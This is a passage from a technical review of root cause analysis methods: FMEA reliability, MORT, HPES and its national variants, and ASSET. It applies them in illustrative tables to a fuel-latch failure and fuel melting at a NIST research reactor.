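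Because an FMEA goes through every step, it can catch failures that a fault tree might miss. Operators might leave the height check out of a fault tree, but an FMEA of the refuelling includes it, so the team has to ask what could go wrong when somebody lowers a gauge onto the latch. The two techniques therefore work well together, and analysts often use the failure modes from an FMEA as the basic events of a fault tree.

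FMEA normally works from the bottom up, but it doesn't have to. Early in a project, before anyone has chosen the parts, analysts usually list the functions of the whole system and work down, still considering one failure at a time.

### Would another team find the same failures?

The team produces both the list of failure modes and the ratings, so their value depends on whether another team would produce similar ones and whether they are correct. Shebl and colleagues studied this in two large teaching hospitals of the same English National Health Service trust. In 2009, a team in each hospital separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the results with their own ward observations and three years of incident reports.

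Both teams described the process well, identifying the same main steps as a researcher who had followed pharmacists on their rounds for two weeks. They were worse at predicting failures. Of 22 relevant incidents in the trust's records, 13 were of a kind that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Neither team had thought of omitted doses, so using a second team did not help to catch them.

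The ratings also differed from the records. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. These differences are weaker evidence against FMEA than the omitted doses. Hospital staff report only some of what goes wrong, so the records understate frequency. Also, a person who reports an incident knows how it ended, whereas an FMEA team rates what could have happened. The NIST accident would show the same gap in severity, since the highest radiation dose was 1.1 rem but a rating of 9 is still defensible. Under-reporting cannot explain the omitted doses, because those incidents were in the records but not in the worksheets.

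Other hospital studies give similar reasons for caution. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, one unit's team listed 378 failure modes and judged 18 unacceptable, while another unit's team listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The units also differed, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the teams. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, which describes a radiotherapy course, advises against comparing RPNs from groups that worked separately. If one department rates a problem at 216 and another rates a different problem at 150, the first isn't necessarily more urgent.

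Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need more than their own experience to identify failures, and that hospitals should not set priorities by FMEA alone. Incident records can supplement that experience. At NIST, the records of earlier unlatchings were sparse, but a team that had looked for them would have had a better basis for the occurrence rating than its own impressions.

### After an event

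An existing FMEA records what the organisation expected to go wrong. Investigators can use it to find out whether the team had listed the failure that happened, how they had rated it, and which assumption behind the ratings was wrong.

Suppose that NIST had analysed the latch in 2015, before it began to replace its refuelling tools, and had rated it 9, 3 and 3. This worksheet is invented. Its RPN would be 81 and its action priority, by today's table, low, so nobody would have had to do anything. After the accident, the investigators would check each rating:

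- Severity: 9 still looks right, because the fuel melted.
- Detection: 3 may have been fair for the old tools, but the new ones made the height check unreliable. A rating of 8 raises the RPN to 216 and the priority to high.
- Occurrence: the NRC's inspectors knew of eight unlatchings between 1981 and 2009, which suggests a rating of perhaps 6. Even with a detection rating of 3, this gives an RPN of 162 and a high priority.

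The two errors call for different corrections. The detection rating became wrong when the tools changed, so the centre would need a rule to reopen the worksheet whenever it adopts a new tool. The Department of Defense requires the same for redesigned parts. The occurrence rating was wrong from the start, because the team had ignored the centre's history. The earlier cases show that this rating was too low, which the accident alone would not prove, since even a rare failure happens sometimes.

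If the failure mode is missing from the worksheet, investigators should find out who was on the team that wrote it and what records they consulted. If no worksheet existed before the event, investigators cannot use one written afterwards to learn what anyone had expected.

Hospitals may seldom use FMEA in response to a safety event. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They chose only one of the eight because of reported adverse events, and the other seven concerned new or recently changed processes. Participants had no time to carry out seven of the remaining proposals.

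Sometimes the team had listed the failure and rated it correctly, but nobody acted. The 2019 handbook is meant to prevent this. According to *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a summary by VDA QMC, the German association's quality centre, the team must assign responsibilities and deadlines and confirm that each action worked. If the action column names an owner and a date but the sensor was never fitted, the worksheet served its purpose, and the investigators need to examine how the organisation assigns, funds and follows up its safety work.

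## MORT: which controls and management functions fell short

The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) is a chart of the measures an organisation should have in place to control its risks, from machine guards to senior managers' policies. After an accident, investigators judge each item on the chart adequate or "less than adequate" (LTA). A MORT investigation also examines management, whereas fault trees and FMEA worksheets tend to stop at the equipment and the people who handle it.

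William G. Johnson, a retired general manager of the US National Safety Council, devised MORT for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the government's nuclear programme. Knox and Eicher (1992), in *MORT User's Manual*, recount that he sorted safety programmes into five levels. The lowest did not meet the regulations, the fourth was the best that leading companies had, and the fifth did not exist yet. Johnson thought each step up might cut disastrous accidents by a factor of ten, though this was his target rather than a measured effect. He tried to design the fifth level by combining aerospace safety methods with the best industrial practice and newer behavioural research.

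From 1971 Johnson and a small team tested his ideas at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, and in February 1973 he submitted the full text. The tree began as a graphical index to that text. According to the Noordwijk Risk Initiative (NRI) Foundation, a Dutch body that now maintains MORT, the text ran to 450 pages, and a user's manual later condensed it into 42 pages of questions. Most people now use the tree and the manual without the full text, although the full text contains the criteria for judging whether something is adequate.

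The foundation published its own edition of the manual in 2002 and a second in 2009. The second edition of the *NRI MORT User's Manual* began as a Dutch translation, but the translators struggled so much to work out what some of the English questions meant that they revised the questions and the tree. Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues, who wrote this edition, also developed a much shorter method, described in *3CA Control Change Cause Analysis Form C* (2010).

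### Harm as unwanted energy

MORT uses a model of accidents from William Haddon, an American injury researcher, in which a harmful flow of energy reaches a vulnerable person or object because the barriers and controls between them are less than adequate. An accident requires all of these elements. "Energy" also covers conditions such as a lack of oxygen. A barrier, such as a fence, exists only to protect, while a control directs energy to do useful work and protects people as a by-product.

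The method has three steps:

1. Define the events to analyse.
2. Describe each event as an unwanted transfer of energy.
3. Test the hypothesis that these transfers resulted from the way the organisation managed its risks.

The first step uses energy trace and barrier analysis, a technique that investigators can also use on its own. They make a table with a row for each transfer of energy. In each row they enter the target (the person or thing harmed), then the energy, then the barriers and controls that should have kept the two apart. They include barriers that a standard required but nobody had installed, and leave procedures and management decisions for later. Then they put the rows in chronological order, check that each follows from the one before, and choose the most important for the MORT chart.

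The table below applies this to the NIST event. Like the MORT analysis that follows, it is an illustration and not an official finding.

| Energy | Target | Barriers and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the gauge during the height check | Latch of element S-1175, probably knocked out of its notch | Design and handling of the gauge |
| Coolant flow from the main pumps | Fuel element, pushed out of position | Latch, height check, latch check |
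| Heat from fission | Fuel and cladding, partly melted | Coolant flow through the element; a limit on power oscillations, which did not exist |
| Fission products | Staff, contaminated; the public, exposed to a very small dose | Cladding, automatic shutdown, confinement building |

The latch in the first row has little value in itself, but without it the table wouldn't explain how the coolant could move the element. Kingston and colleagues recommend including such targets to keep the sequence complete. The third row shows that the power oscillations gave the operators one more chance to prevent the damage. The fault tree for an unsecured element left this out because it ended when the reactor started up.

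The energy model suits a reactor, where coolant, heat and radiation physically flow. Kingston and colleagues apply MORT to the loss of anything valuable, including a reputation, but to analyse a loss like that, investigators first have to decide what counts as the energy and what would have been a barrier to it.

### The chart

The losses are at the top of the MORT chart, with two possible explanations beneath them. Either the organisation overlooked or neglected something, which MORT users call "oversights and omissions", or it had knowingly accepted the risk, which they call "assumed risks".

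The branch for oversights and omissions has two halves. One covers specific control factors: the energy, the target, barriers and controls, local supervision of the work, and the response after the accident. The other covers management system factors, which Sklet lists as policy, its implementation and the system for assessing risks. A fault in the first half often has a corresponding fault in the second. For example, if one procedure was incomplete, investigators also examine how the organisation writes and checks all its procedures.

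Sklet describes MORT as a graphical checklist, which is more accurate than calling it a fault tree because users don't calculate cut sets or probabilities from it. The chart looks like a fault tree, with AND and OR gates, but only two of its 93 gates are AND gates, and Kingston and colleagues write that investigators can safely ignore the gates.

One of the two AND gates joins the specific factors to the management factors, so according to the chart an oversight always involves both. Knox and Eicher justify this by saying that the two had always occurred together in the cases they knew. The gate discourages investigators from blaming an operator and stopping there. But the chart also assumes a management failure from the start, so a MORT investigation's conclusion that management failed is weak evidence that it did. The evidence has to come from the particular failures the investigators document.

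### Assumed risks

An assumed risk is one that somebody analysed and that managers at the proper level then accepted. Knox and Eicher treat every contributing factor as an oversight until investigators show that it was an assumed risk, so the burden of proof is on the organisation.

The assumed-risk category is necessary because no organisation can remove every risk. Managers may have made no mistake if they correctly estimated that an accident was very unlikely, accepted the remaining risk for good reasons, and the accident happened anyway. Investigators record each possible assumed risk in a separate table as they work through the chart, and later examine who made the decision and how. One example from Kingston and colleagues is a team that skipped a job safety analysis because it considered the job low in risk. Investigators would need to check whether that was reasonable.

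NIST would have had difficulty claiming the earlier cases of unlatched fuel as an assumed risk. The centre had almost no records of them, so there is little sign that anyone had analysed the danger before accepting it. If managers had accepted the risk based on a calculated rate of one unsecured start-up in 1,350 years, investigators would still have had to ask whether the analysis was less than adequate, because that figure wrongly assumed that the two checks were independent.

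Investigators need records from before the event to establish that a risk was assumed. After an accident, a manager has reason to say that the organisation had known of the danger and weighed it, since this sounds better than having missed it.

### Answering and coding the questions

Kingston and colleagues recommend that two people work through the chart from top to bottom and left to right, with a fresh copy for each energy transfer. For each item, they follow the same sequence:

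1. If the item is irrelevant to the event, they cross it out.
2. If they lack the evidence or a standard to judge it by, they colour it blue and add it to a list of further enquiries.
3. If the evidence shows that it was adequate, they colour it green.
4. If it was less than adequate, they colour it red and write down the problem, the evidence and the standard.

The standard can be a regulation, a code of practice or a procedure. Requiring one partly makes up for the loss of Johnson's criteria, because investigators can't mark an item red based only on a feeling that something should have been better.

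In the NIST event, the coolant was what Kingston and colleagues call a functional energy, one that the system needs. For such an energy they ask, "Was the energy applied at the right time and in the right amount?" The pumps delivered their normal flow, but an element was loose, and operators should apply energy only when the barriers are adequate. Investigators still could not code this item red at once, because the licence allowed staff to check the fuel by measuring its height with the pumps running. Running the pumps before the fuel had passed a check therefore did not in itself break the rules. The item stays blue until someone finds out which rules applied during the month of delay.

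The next question is "Was diversion impracticable?" Diverting the coolant was impracticable because the fuel needs it. The reactor's designers therefore relied on the latch to hold the fuel against the flow. Investigators would record that reliance as a possible assumed risk and look for the analysis behind it.

The last example concerns the response after the accident. Knox and Eicher ask whether the organisation gave the facts to officials "accurately and in a timely manner". NIST's initial understatement of the power oscillations falls under this question. It didn't cause the accident, so a team that looked only for causes would probably not have examined it.

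### From the failed check to policy

The following path starts at the latch check on the evening of 4 January and leads up to the centre's senior management:

| Item | Evidence | Standard | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch check | The crew turned the tool the wrong way | The licence, which required turning in the latching direction only | Red |
| Supervision | The crew chief was in the control room | Not yet known: did any rule require the chief to be at the reactor top? | Blue |
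| Procedures | The written procedure lacked steps needed to make sure that the fuel latched | The licence, which required an effective check after every refuelling | Red |
| Implementation | The centre had not acted on known problems | The reviewers' recommendation of 2012 to track and correct faults | Red |
| Policy | Unlatched fuel recurred for decades with almost no record | Not yet known: what did the centre's policy require after such a case? | Blue |

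Investigators code supervision blue until they find out whether the rules allowed the chief to be in the control room. If so, the fault is in the rules, and the red item belongs under procedures or policy. A chief at the reactor top might have noticed the mistake, but investigators know this only because the check failed, so it is not enough reason to code supervision red as well.

The implementation item is the one most clearly missing from NIST's own analysis. A team using MORT would have had to give this item a colour, and the 2012 recommendation would have made green hard to defend, though this is easier to see now that the NRC's inspectors have pointed it out. NIST's working group might still have coloured the item blue and left it there, because using the chart would not have given the group the independence to assess it.

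### The size of the chart and who may use it

Published descriptions of MORT list about 100 generic problems but disagree on how many causes lie beneath them. Within a few paragraphs, the IAEA gives both 200 basic causes and up to 1,500 potential causal factors. Knox and Eicher count over 1,500 basic events.

Repetition probably explains part of the difference between the counts of 1,500 and 200 basic events. To save space, the chart's designers drew many branches once and marked the other places where they apply. In the 2009 chart, these repeats add about 180 gates to the 93 drawn. If repetition inflated the number of basic events in the same proportion, removing the repeats would reduce 1,500 to about 500, still well above 200. The lower figure may come from a shorter version of the chart or a coarser way of counting. For the full chart, 1,500 is the better figure because Knox and Eicher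 worked at the centre that developed MORT.

Organisations don't need a licence to use MORT, although some accounts treat it as a licensed product. The IAEA explains that the method is free, while some versions and their software are commercial. The Atomic Energy Commission's contract required the developers to put their work in the public domain. The NRI Foundation continues this policy and lets anyone copy its manual with acknowledgement, but not sell it for profit. An organisation may still have to pay for software, training or an expert.

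### What it costs

The work MORT requires is a bigger obstacle than its price. Analysing the four energy transfers at NIST would take four copies of the chart, or up to 6,000 items. Investigators would cross out most of these at a glance, and could leave out the less important transfers. Sklet thinks investigators need extensive training to use MORT on complex accidents. Knox and Eicher, who wanted people to use MORT, admit that even a well-qualified newcomer is likely to find it "somewhat overwhelming" at first.

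The IAEA considers MORT unsuitable for routine investigations by nuclear plant staff, but also reports that users found it easy to adapt for quick analyses of simple events. Both can be true if the quick version covers only a few branches, but then it loses much of the completeness that is the reason for using MORT. Sklet names two simplified derivatives, the Project Evaluation Tree and the Safety Management and Organisation Review Technique. The short method from Kingston and colleagues takes a team 30 to 60 minutes for each significant event and about half a day for a typical case.

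The full chart is therefore best kept for serious events in which management may have played a part, such as the fuel melting at NIST. The unlatchings of the 2000s caused no such damage, so a MORT investigation of each one would hardly have been justified, but a single investigation of the whole series might have been.

### The case for and against a universal checklist

The main argument for a universal checklist is that investigators overlook things, especially those their own organisation has long neglected. Knox and Eicher observe that an accident report often seems complete on a first reading, but that readers find gaps when they go through it again with the chart. They designed some overlap into the chart because they would rather investigators ask the right question twice than not at all. They expect working through the chart to protect investigators from their own pet theories.

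In an exercise from the Joint Research Centre (2018), a team applied a sample of MORT questions to a thorough accident report by the US Chemical Safety Board and could answer most of them. Because the team started with a finished investigation, the exercise doesn't show whether MORT would have led the original investigators to anything they had missed.

Ziedelis and Noel argue that a list of categories encourages investigators to stop thinking once they find one that fits, and gives them a false sense that the right answer must be on the list. Knox and Eicher let analysts add branches for situations the chart doesn't cover, but this helps only investigators who have already noticed that something is missing. Fault trees have the same weakness, but a gap in a fault tree affects only the team that drew it, whereas everyone who uses the same MORT chart shares its gaps.

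The items on the chart also vary in how well evidence supports them. Johnson ranked the kinds of proof behind MORT's contents, and the NRI Foundation quotes his scale, which ends with "logic or common sense" and "innovative hunch". He preferred better-supported ideas but used weaker ones to fill gaps. This is reasonable for a list of questions, since a hunch can be worth checking. But the chart is a poor basis for recommendations, because an item's presence on it doesn't prove that correcting that item will prevent accidents.

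Investigators are supposed to reconstruct the sequence of events and trace the energy before they open the chart. This order makes them less likely to look only for problems on the list, because they already have facts that need explaining. If an important fact remains unexplained after they have coloured every item, the list is incomplete for that event. Investigators who begin with the chart cannot check it for gaps in this way.

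A more basic problem is that "less than adequate" judges a control without explaining why it fell short. A MORT team that colours training red explains no more than NIST did when it listed training as a root cause. In their shorter method, Kingston and colleagues advise against describing an event by what somebody did not do, because this discourages investigators from asking why the person acted that way. The red code for the latch check has this defect. It records that two operators turned a tool the wrong way, but not why they accepted the odd reading and finished their shift believing the fuel was secure.

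## HPES: why people's actions made sense when they took them

Investigators who use the Human Performance Enhancement System (HPES) look for whatever made a wrong action seem right to the person who took it. The IAEA advises them to start by assuming that everyone came to work to do a good job, though they may later find malice. Error precursors are circumstances that lead even qualified, dedicated people into mistakes. At NIST, the new refuelling tools were probably an error precursor, because they gave the evening crew an innocent explanation for an odd height reading.

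### Where HPES came from

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an association of US nuclear utilities, developed HPES in the 1980s. Bishop and LaRhette (1987), in *Managing Human Performance*, describe an extended pilot programme at several utilities, although the IAEA's 2015 manual dates HPES to 1990. Workers reported their own errors without being punished, and a specially trained coordinator at the plant investigated the causes. According to *The human performance evaluation system at Virginia Power*, a conference paper from about 1989, INPO modelled HPES on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an anonymous scheme that NASA ran for the Federal Aviation Administration. By then, 34 US utilities and three foreign ones were taking part in HPES.

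The 1990 date is that of INPO's good-practice document on root cause analysis. The IAEA's *Review of methodologies for analysis of safety incidents at NPPs* (2002) cites both this document and an HPES coordinators' manual from December 1987. In *Evaluation of incident analysis practices in the Finnish nuclear power industry*, Kettunen and Laakso (1999) trace HPES to NASA's space programmes instead, but they may have confused these with the aviation scheme.

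### Task analysis

HPES investigators first use procedures, work orders and briefing notes to establish how someone should have done the task. Then they walk through it, preferably with the people involved, to find out how those people actually did it. This gives them a list of differences between the two and questions for the interviews.

At NIST the paper stage would have been difficult, because the written procedure was incomplete. Investigators would have had to piece together the correct method from the licence, the design of the tool and the knowledge of experienced operators. In a walk-through with a dummy element, they could also have learned what a latch in the wrong position feels like from the top of the reactor, and whether the old and new tools feel different.

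According to the IAEA, many problems with equipment and surroundings are almost impossible to recognise without a walk-through. But investigators can't always get into the area after an accident, and the original operators may be unavailable, in which case the IAEA suggests using someone who normally does the job. At NIST this could have misled investigators, because a practised operator might have found the latch check easy. Task analysis also identifies the gaps without explaining them.

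### Interviews

According to the IAEA, the best time for an interview is between 2 and 72 hours after the event, before memories fade and opinions harden. The interviewer should be trained and should have no close professional or personal ties to the interviewee. They meet somewhere quiet, away from the scene. The interviewer explains that this is not a disciplinary process and takes notes, which the interviewee doesn't have to sign.

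Interviewers begin with broad questions and then narrow them down, to learn what people saw, knew and expected, which logs rarely record. With the evening crew, "How did the check go?" would be a better opening than "Why did you turn the tool the wrong way?", which reveals what the investigators have concluded.

At NIST, the best time to interview the operators had passed before anyone knew there was something to investigate. The latch check took place on an evening shift 30 days before the fuel melted, so by the time the operators had to recall it, they knew how badly it had ended. The IAEA's 2002 review warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that someone's judgement at the time was better than it was. An operator could sincerely remember doubting the reading more than he or she really did. Video can correct a false memory of what people did, but not of what they thought.

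Fear of blame also makes interviews less reliable. According to the 2002 review, continued use of HPES at some plants helped create an atmosphere in which people could admit mistakes. Even then, an interview requires someone who can remember and explain their reasons, and investigators can't assume that an AI model can do this.

### Change analysis

In a change analysis, investigators compare the event with a case in which the work went well, such as an earlier performance of the same task or a similar task. If neither exists, they can use a simulation. They then list the differences and judge whether each one affected the outcome.

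The results depend heavily on which events are compared. The table below compares the NIST event with two earlier refuellings, the one immediately before it and one in 2015. The entries are illustrative, and investigators would have to check them against the centre's records.

| Feature of the 2021 event | New since the previous refuelling? | New since 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement tools | Probably not | Yes |
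| Operators with little practice at the latch check | Perhaps not | Probably |
| A month of switching the coolant pumps on and off before start-up | Yes | Yes |

The latch was probably out of its notch before the delay began, but investigators who compare this refuelling with the previous one might conclude that the delay caused the accident, because the pump switching stands out. The comparison with 2015 also draws attention to the tools and the loss of experience. The IAEA warns that investigators using change analysis can overlook gradual changes, such as the departure of experienced staff over several years, and can accept an obvious but wrong answer.

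Some causes were present all along. If the written procedure was already incomplete in 2015, neither comparison would reveal that. Investigators also need to check whether the earlier refuelling went well, since the centre had a history of unlatched fuel and an uneventful start-up does not prove that every element was secure.

Even with a good comparison, change analysis usually identifies direct causes, not root causes. It is also unsuitable for a task nobody has done before.

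### Barrier analysis

Barrier analysis resembles the energy trace and barrier analysis used with MORT, except that investigators include procedures and other administrative barriers from the start. It has five steps, illustrated here with the NIST event:

1. Identify the hazard and the target. The hazard is the force of the coolant flow, and the target is the fuel element.
2. List every barrier that could have protected the target. These include the latch, the height check, the latch check, the clutch on the tool, and a final check after the last pump start.
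3. Judge how each barrier performed. None of them prevented a start-up with a loose element.
4. Find out why each one failed. The gauge could not distinguish a full latch from a partial one, for example, and the crew bypassed the clutch. Investigators would have to ask the crew why.
5. Work out how each failure affected the outcome. The failure of the height check would have mattered much less if the latch check had worked.

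The final check would have come after the month of pump switching. NIST's procedures required it, but AIP reported that the training omitted it and that operators were prone to forget it, especially when the pumps had run so often. This is a promising step to correct, because a check just before start-up can detect an element that came loose at any time since refuelling.

Investigators also record the barriers that worked. At NIST, the automatic shutdown and the confinement building help explain why the public received such a small dose.

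The main risk in barrier analysis is leaving a barrier off the list. Someone unfamiliar with the refuelling tools might not know they had a clutch, and would then never ask why the crew bypassed it. The IAEA therefore wants people with technical experience of the area to take part.

### The event and causal factor chart

Investigators start the event and causal factor chart early and add to it as they learn more. They usually put the accident on it first, then reconstruct what came before and after. Occurrences run from left to right, and their conditions usually go in ovals. According to Kettunen and Laakso, such a chart is much more useful than a long narrative for a complicated event.

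The following small chart of the NIST event, in table form, is an illustration and not the one that NIST drew:

| Occurrence | Conditions | Failed or missing barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January, day shift: the gauge probably knocks the latch out of its notch | The operators have trouble getting the tool onto the element and can't see the fuel | Height check |
| 4 January, evening: the crew turns the tool the wrong way and accepts an odd reading | One operator has never done the check, the other not for over two years; the crew chief is elsewhere; the tools are new | Latch check, written procedure, clutch |
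| 4 January to 3 February: the coolant flow pushes the element out of position | The start-up is delayed, and operators switch the pumps on and off to control the temperature | Final check after the last pump start |
| 3 February: the operators raise the power and the fuel overheats | The power reading oscillates, but the operators don't recognise this as a sign of loose fuel | Numerical limit on oscillations |

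Switching the pumps on and off was routine, and the chart shows its effect on the element without labelling it a mistake. The chart also makes gaps in the evidence easier to find. For example, investigators would still need to find out whether anyone attempted the final check and what the operators thought when they saw the power oscillate.

Drawing a good chart takes time and experience. A chart is less useful for a recurring problem, such as decades of unlatched fuel, unless the cases form one connected sequence.

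### Asking why, and when to stop

Investigators find the underlying causes by taking each condition on the chart and asking why it existed. They then treat the answer as an effect that needs a cause of its own. For the odd height reading at NIST, the questions might run as follows:

1. Why did the crew accept the reading? They believed that the new tools explained it.
2. Why did this explanation satisfy them? They could not see the fuel, and the newly licensed operator did not know that a badly latched element could cause a radiation incident.
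3. Why did the operator not know this? The training had not prepared the operator for the check.
4. Why did the centre let an untrained operator do the check? Experienced people had been leaving, and management did not properly oversee the staffing of refuelling.
5. Why had they been leaving? One reason may have been that other federal bodies paid more.

The second answer makes the crew's decision look much less careless, because an operator who was unaware of the danger had little reason to suspect anything worse. But these answers don't explain why the crew worked without the written procedure or why they bypassed the clutch, and each of those questions needs its own line of inquiry. The IAEA advises leaving this stage until late in a human performance investigation, because several influences usually act together and investigators often can't specify them earlier.

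Under HPES, investigators stop when one of five conditions applies:

- The organisation has no control over the correction of the cause.
- The correction would cost too much.
- They have fully explained the effect.
- They can find no other causes that explain it.
- Further analysis would not help to correct the original problem.

The first two conditions depend on the organisation's powers and budget, not on what happened. Under the first, investigators working for the centre's managers would stop before reaching the pay gap, but those working for the director of NIST might not.

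Cost has a similar effect. Suppose investigators traced the accident to the design of the latch, and a safer design would require a new upper grid plate. A laboratory that could afford the plate would treat the design as a root cause, while a poorer one would stop at tools and training, even though the latch was equally easy to dislodge in both. Investigators can reduce this problem by recording the causes they set aside and naming who could correct them, since a regulator or parent organisation may have powers and money that the plant lacks.

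The third and fourth conditions depend on what the investigators know. A team that didn't know about the earlier unlatchings might find the training gap and consider the event fully explained.

### What an analysis costs and where it is weak

A full HPES analysis takes 200 to 300 person-hours on average, according to the IAEA. Three people working 40-hour weeks would need roughly two weeks, within the 28 days the IAEA gives as a typical deadline for a root cause investigation. Investigators can use a shortened version for smaller events. Investigators also assign codes to the causes they find, so others can look for trends.

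The IAEA's main criticism of HPES is that it gives investigators little help in finding organisational causes. In the NIST example, investigators who start from the odd reading can get as far as staffing, but that line of questioning does not lead to the neglected 2012 recommendation. They would find it only if they also asked why the earlier unlatchings had not led to better checks.

The IAEA's 2002 review makes the same criticism, but also says HPES gives consistent results when people without a human factors background use it after limited training. This is the opinion of participants in a research project, some of whose organisations used HPES, and the review gives no measurements to support it.

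### The methods that grew out of HPES

The NRC developed the Human Performance Investigation Process (HPIP) for its own investigations. Its later guide, *The Human Performance Evaluation Process* (HPEP), helps NRC inspectors judge whether a plant has investigated human errors properly. As the IAEA describes it, HPEP distinguishes errors that cause an event directly from those that set up the conditions for it, worsen its consequences or delay recovery. This distinction is useful at NIST, where the evening crew's mistake may have left an earlier fault in place without causing a new one. HPEP has 11 modules of common causes, including staffing and supervision, but none specifically for senior management. When the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary adapted HPIP, it filled that gap by adding the management factors from MORT.

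South Korea's version, K-HPES, replaces the original analysis of behaviour with a model of how operators think. Investigators classify causes under nine headings, such as knowledge, workload and communication. One of the headings is organisation, so investigators have to at least consider organisational causes.

Japan's J-HPES takes investigators further into management. They begin with a "trigger action", a human action that contributes directly to an abnormal change in the state of the machinery, and use a modified fault tree to trace its causes. A revised version, HINT/J-HPES, specifies four levels to search in order. For the knock to the latch, the search might run:

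1. The people involved: the operators had trouble getting the gauge onto the element.
2. The workplace: the tools were new, and nobody could see the fuel.
3. The control of the work: the written procedure was incomplete.
4. Management: training fell short, and nobody had noticed that the new tools made the height check unreliable.

This order makes it harder to stop at the operators. But if the evening crew left the latch as they found it, their failed check changed nothing in the machinery. It would not strictly count as a trigger action, although it was one of the last chances to prevent the accident. With HPES, as with MORT, investigators who always search as far as management are also likely to find something wrong there, whether or not it mattered. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) calls this the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find"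 principle.

The Swedish nuclear industry has used its own adaptation, MTO (Man-Technology-Organisation), since the 1990s. Investigators draw the sequence of events, add the causes, mark where the work departed from normal practice, and identify the barriers that failed or were missing. They give equal attention to human, technical and organisational factors, so MTO also suits equipment failures in which nobody made an obvious mistake. Investigators using it at NIST would have had good reason to examine whether the latch was defective.

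The three kinds of factor get equal attention even though they may not have contributed equally, and examining them all properly takes time. Kettunen and Laakso describe MTO as rather resource-intensive. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, which published Hollnagel and Speziali's study, considers MTO suitable for moderately complex incidents but possibly excessive for simple ones.

MTO investigators ask what could have stopped the sequence once it had begun, and what the organisation could have done earlier to prevent it. The second question covers much of what HPES misses. At NIST, it leads investigators to the earlier unlatchings and the 2012 recommendation, which were not part of the sequence that began on 4 January. But the question sets no limit on how far back to look, so investigators who looked only at the most recent refuellings could still miss both.

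## ASSET: why the weakness was not found before the event

ASSET investigators assume that whatever failed already had a weakness before the event, and they ask why the plant had not found and corrected it. This is a narrower version of the MTO question of what the organisation could have done earlier.

### The missions and the guidelines

The IAEA began offering Assessment of Safety Significant Events Teams in 1986. When an operator or regulator requested a mission, the IAEA recruited experts with long experience of running nuclear plants in different countries. They worked with the plant's staff to review the events it had reported over a given period and analyse a few serious ones in depth. Their main task was to decide whether the plant's corrective actions were appropriate and complete. The missions were not inspections, and the teams did not judge the overall safety of a plant.

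The first ASSET guidelines appeared in 1990. In December of that year, consultants meeting in Vienna recommended new definitions of direct and root causes, and the IAEA's revised *ASSET guidelines* (1991) contain the results. ASSET missions had already been running for five years by 1991, although the IAEA's 2015 manual dates the method to that year.

### From the event to the root cause

The definitions form a chain:

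1. An event is anything the plant has to report, from an anomaly to an accident.
2. An occurrence is a failure of people, a procedure or equipment to perform as expected. Most events consist of several occurrences.
3. The direct cause of an occurrence is the latent weakness that already existed in whatever failed.
4. The root cause is the deficiency in the plant's surveillance programme that left this weakness in place.

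Surveillance includes every check during operation that people are still proficient, procedures still usable and equipment still working. It fails if the checks don't detect the weakness, or if staff detect it but don't correct it. The guidelines call these two parts of surveillance "detection" and "restoration".

Investigators also look for what contributed to the latent weakness and to the deficient surveillance that failed to find it. A latent weakness arises because something was not good enough when it entered service or deteriorated afterwards. Surveillance is deficient because the policy is unsuitable or the programme is poorly managed.

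These definitions shift the usual labels by one step. The table below illustrates them with the latch check at NIST. Its last row assumes that nobody had tested the operators on the check.

| Fact | Usual label | ASSET label |
|---|---|---|
| The crew turned the tool the wrong way | Direct cause of the failed check | Occurrence |
| The operators lacked the skill, because their training fell short | Root cause | Direct cause: a latent weakness and its contributor |
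| Nobody had tested whether they could do the check | Often not examined | Root cause |

An ASSET analysis that stopped at NIST's first root cause, inadequate training, would therefore be only half finished. Investigators would also ask why the centre didn't know that its operators couldn't do the check. The same question applies to an AI developer that discovers an incident long after it happened.

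The definition of a root cause includes a stop rule, under which investigators go no further than the management of surveillance. The IAEA tells them not to pursue human errors outside the control of the plant's management, such as those of a designer or manufacturer. If the latch had a design fault, they would ask why the plant's checks had not revealed it. They would not pursue the pay gap or the NRC's inspection programme.

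This makes the method easier to apply, but it also makes investigators assume a surveillance deficiency instead of discovering one. According to the guidelines, an event shows that somebody failed to detect or correct a weakness in time. But no plant can test for everything, and it may have been reasonable not to look for a weakness that was very unlikely or too expensive to look for. MORT users can record an assumed risk in such a case, but the ASSET definitions don't allow for one. The useful part of an ASSET finding is therefore which check was missing and whether the plant could realistically have made it.

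### Choosing the occurrences

Investigators first write a narrative of the event, list its occurrences in chronological order, and connect them in a logic tree. The earliest occurrences are at the bottom and the event is at the top. Two occurrences are side by side if both were necessary for the next one. Unlike a fault tree, the logic tree contains only what happened.

The IAEA's *Root cause analysis for fire events at nuclear power plants* (1999), which adapts ASSET to fires, recommends wording each occurrence in the form "something or someone fails to do a specified task". In its invented example, a welder's hot debris sets fire to rubbish in a cable passage. "Lack of inspections" would be a poor title for one of the occurrences because it does not show whether someone neglected to organise inspections or no procedure required any, and these failures need different corrections.

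The recommended form conflicts with the advice of Kingston and colleagues not to describe an event by what somebody did not do. The ASSET wording shows what the plant expected, but it can make an action look like simple negligence. An investigator can also ask the HPES question of why the action made sense before moving on to the latent weakness.

Whether something counts as an occurrence depends on what the plant expected of it. In the invented fire, a seal around cables gave way in the heat. If the seal was meant to resist fire, its failure is an occurrence. If it was only meant to keep fire-suppressing gas from leaking, it performed as expected, and the fault lies with the people who specified it.

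Investigators then choose which occurrences to analyse, preferably by calculating how much each one raised the risk of a serious accident. Without such a calculation, they can rank occurrences by actual harm, with death, injury and high radiation doses to people at the top. The choice of occurrences can determine the findings.

### A completed form

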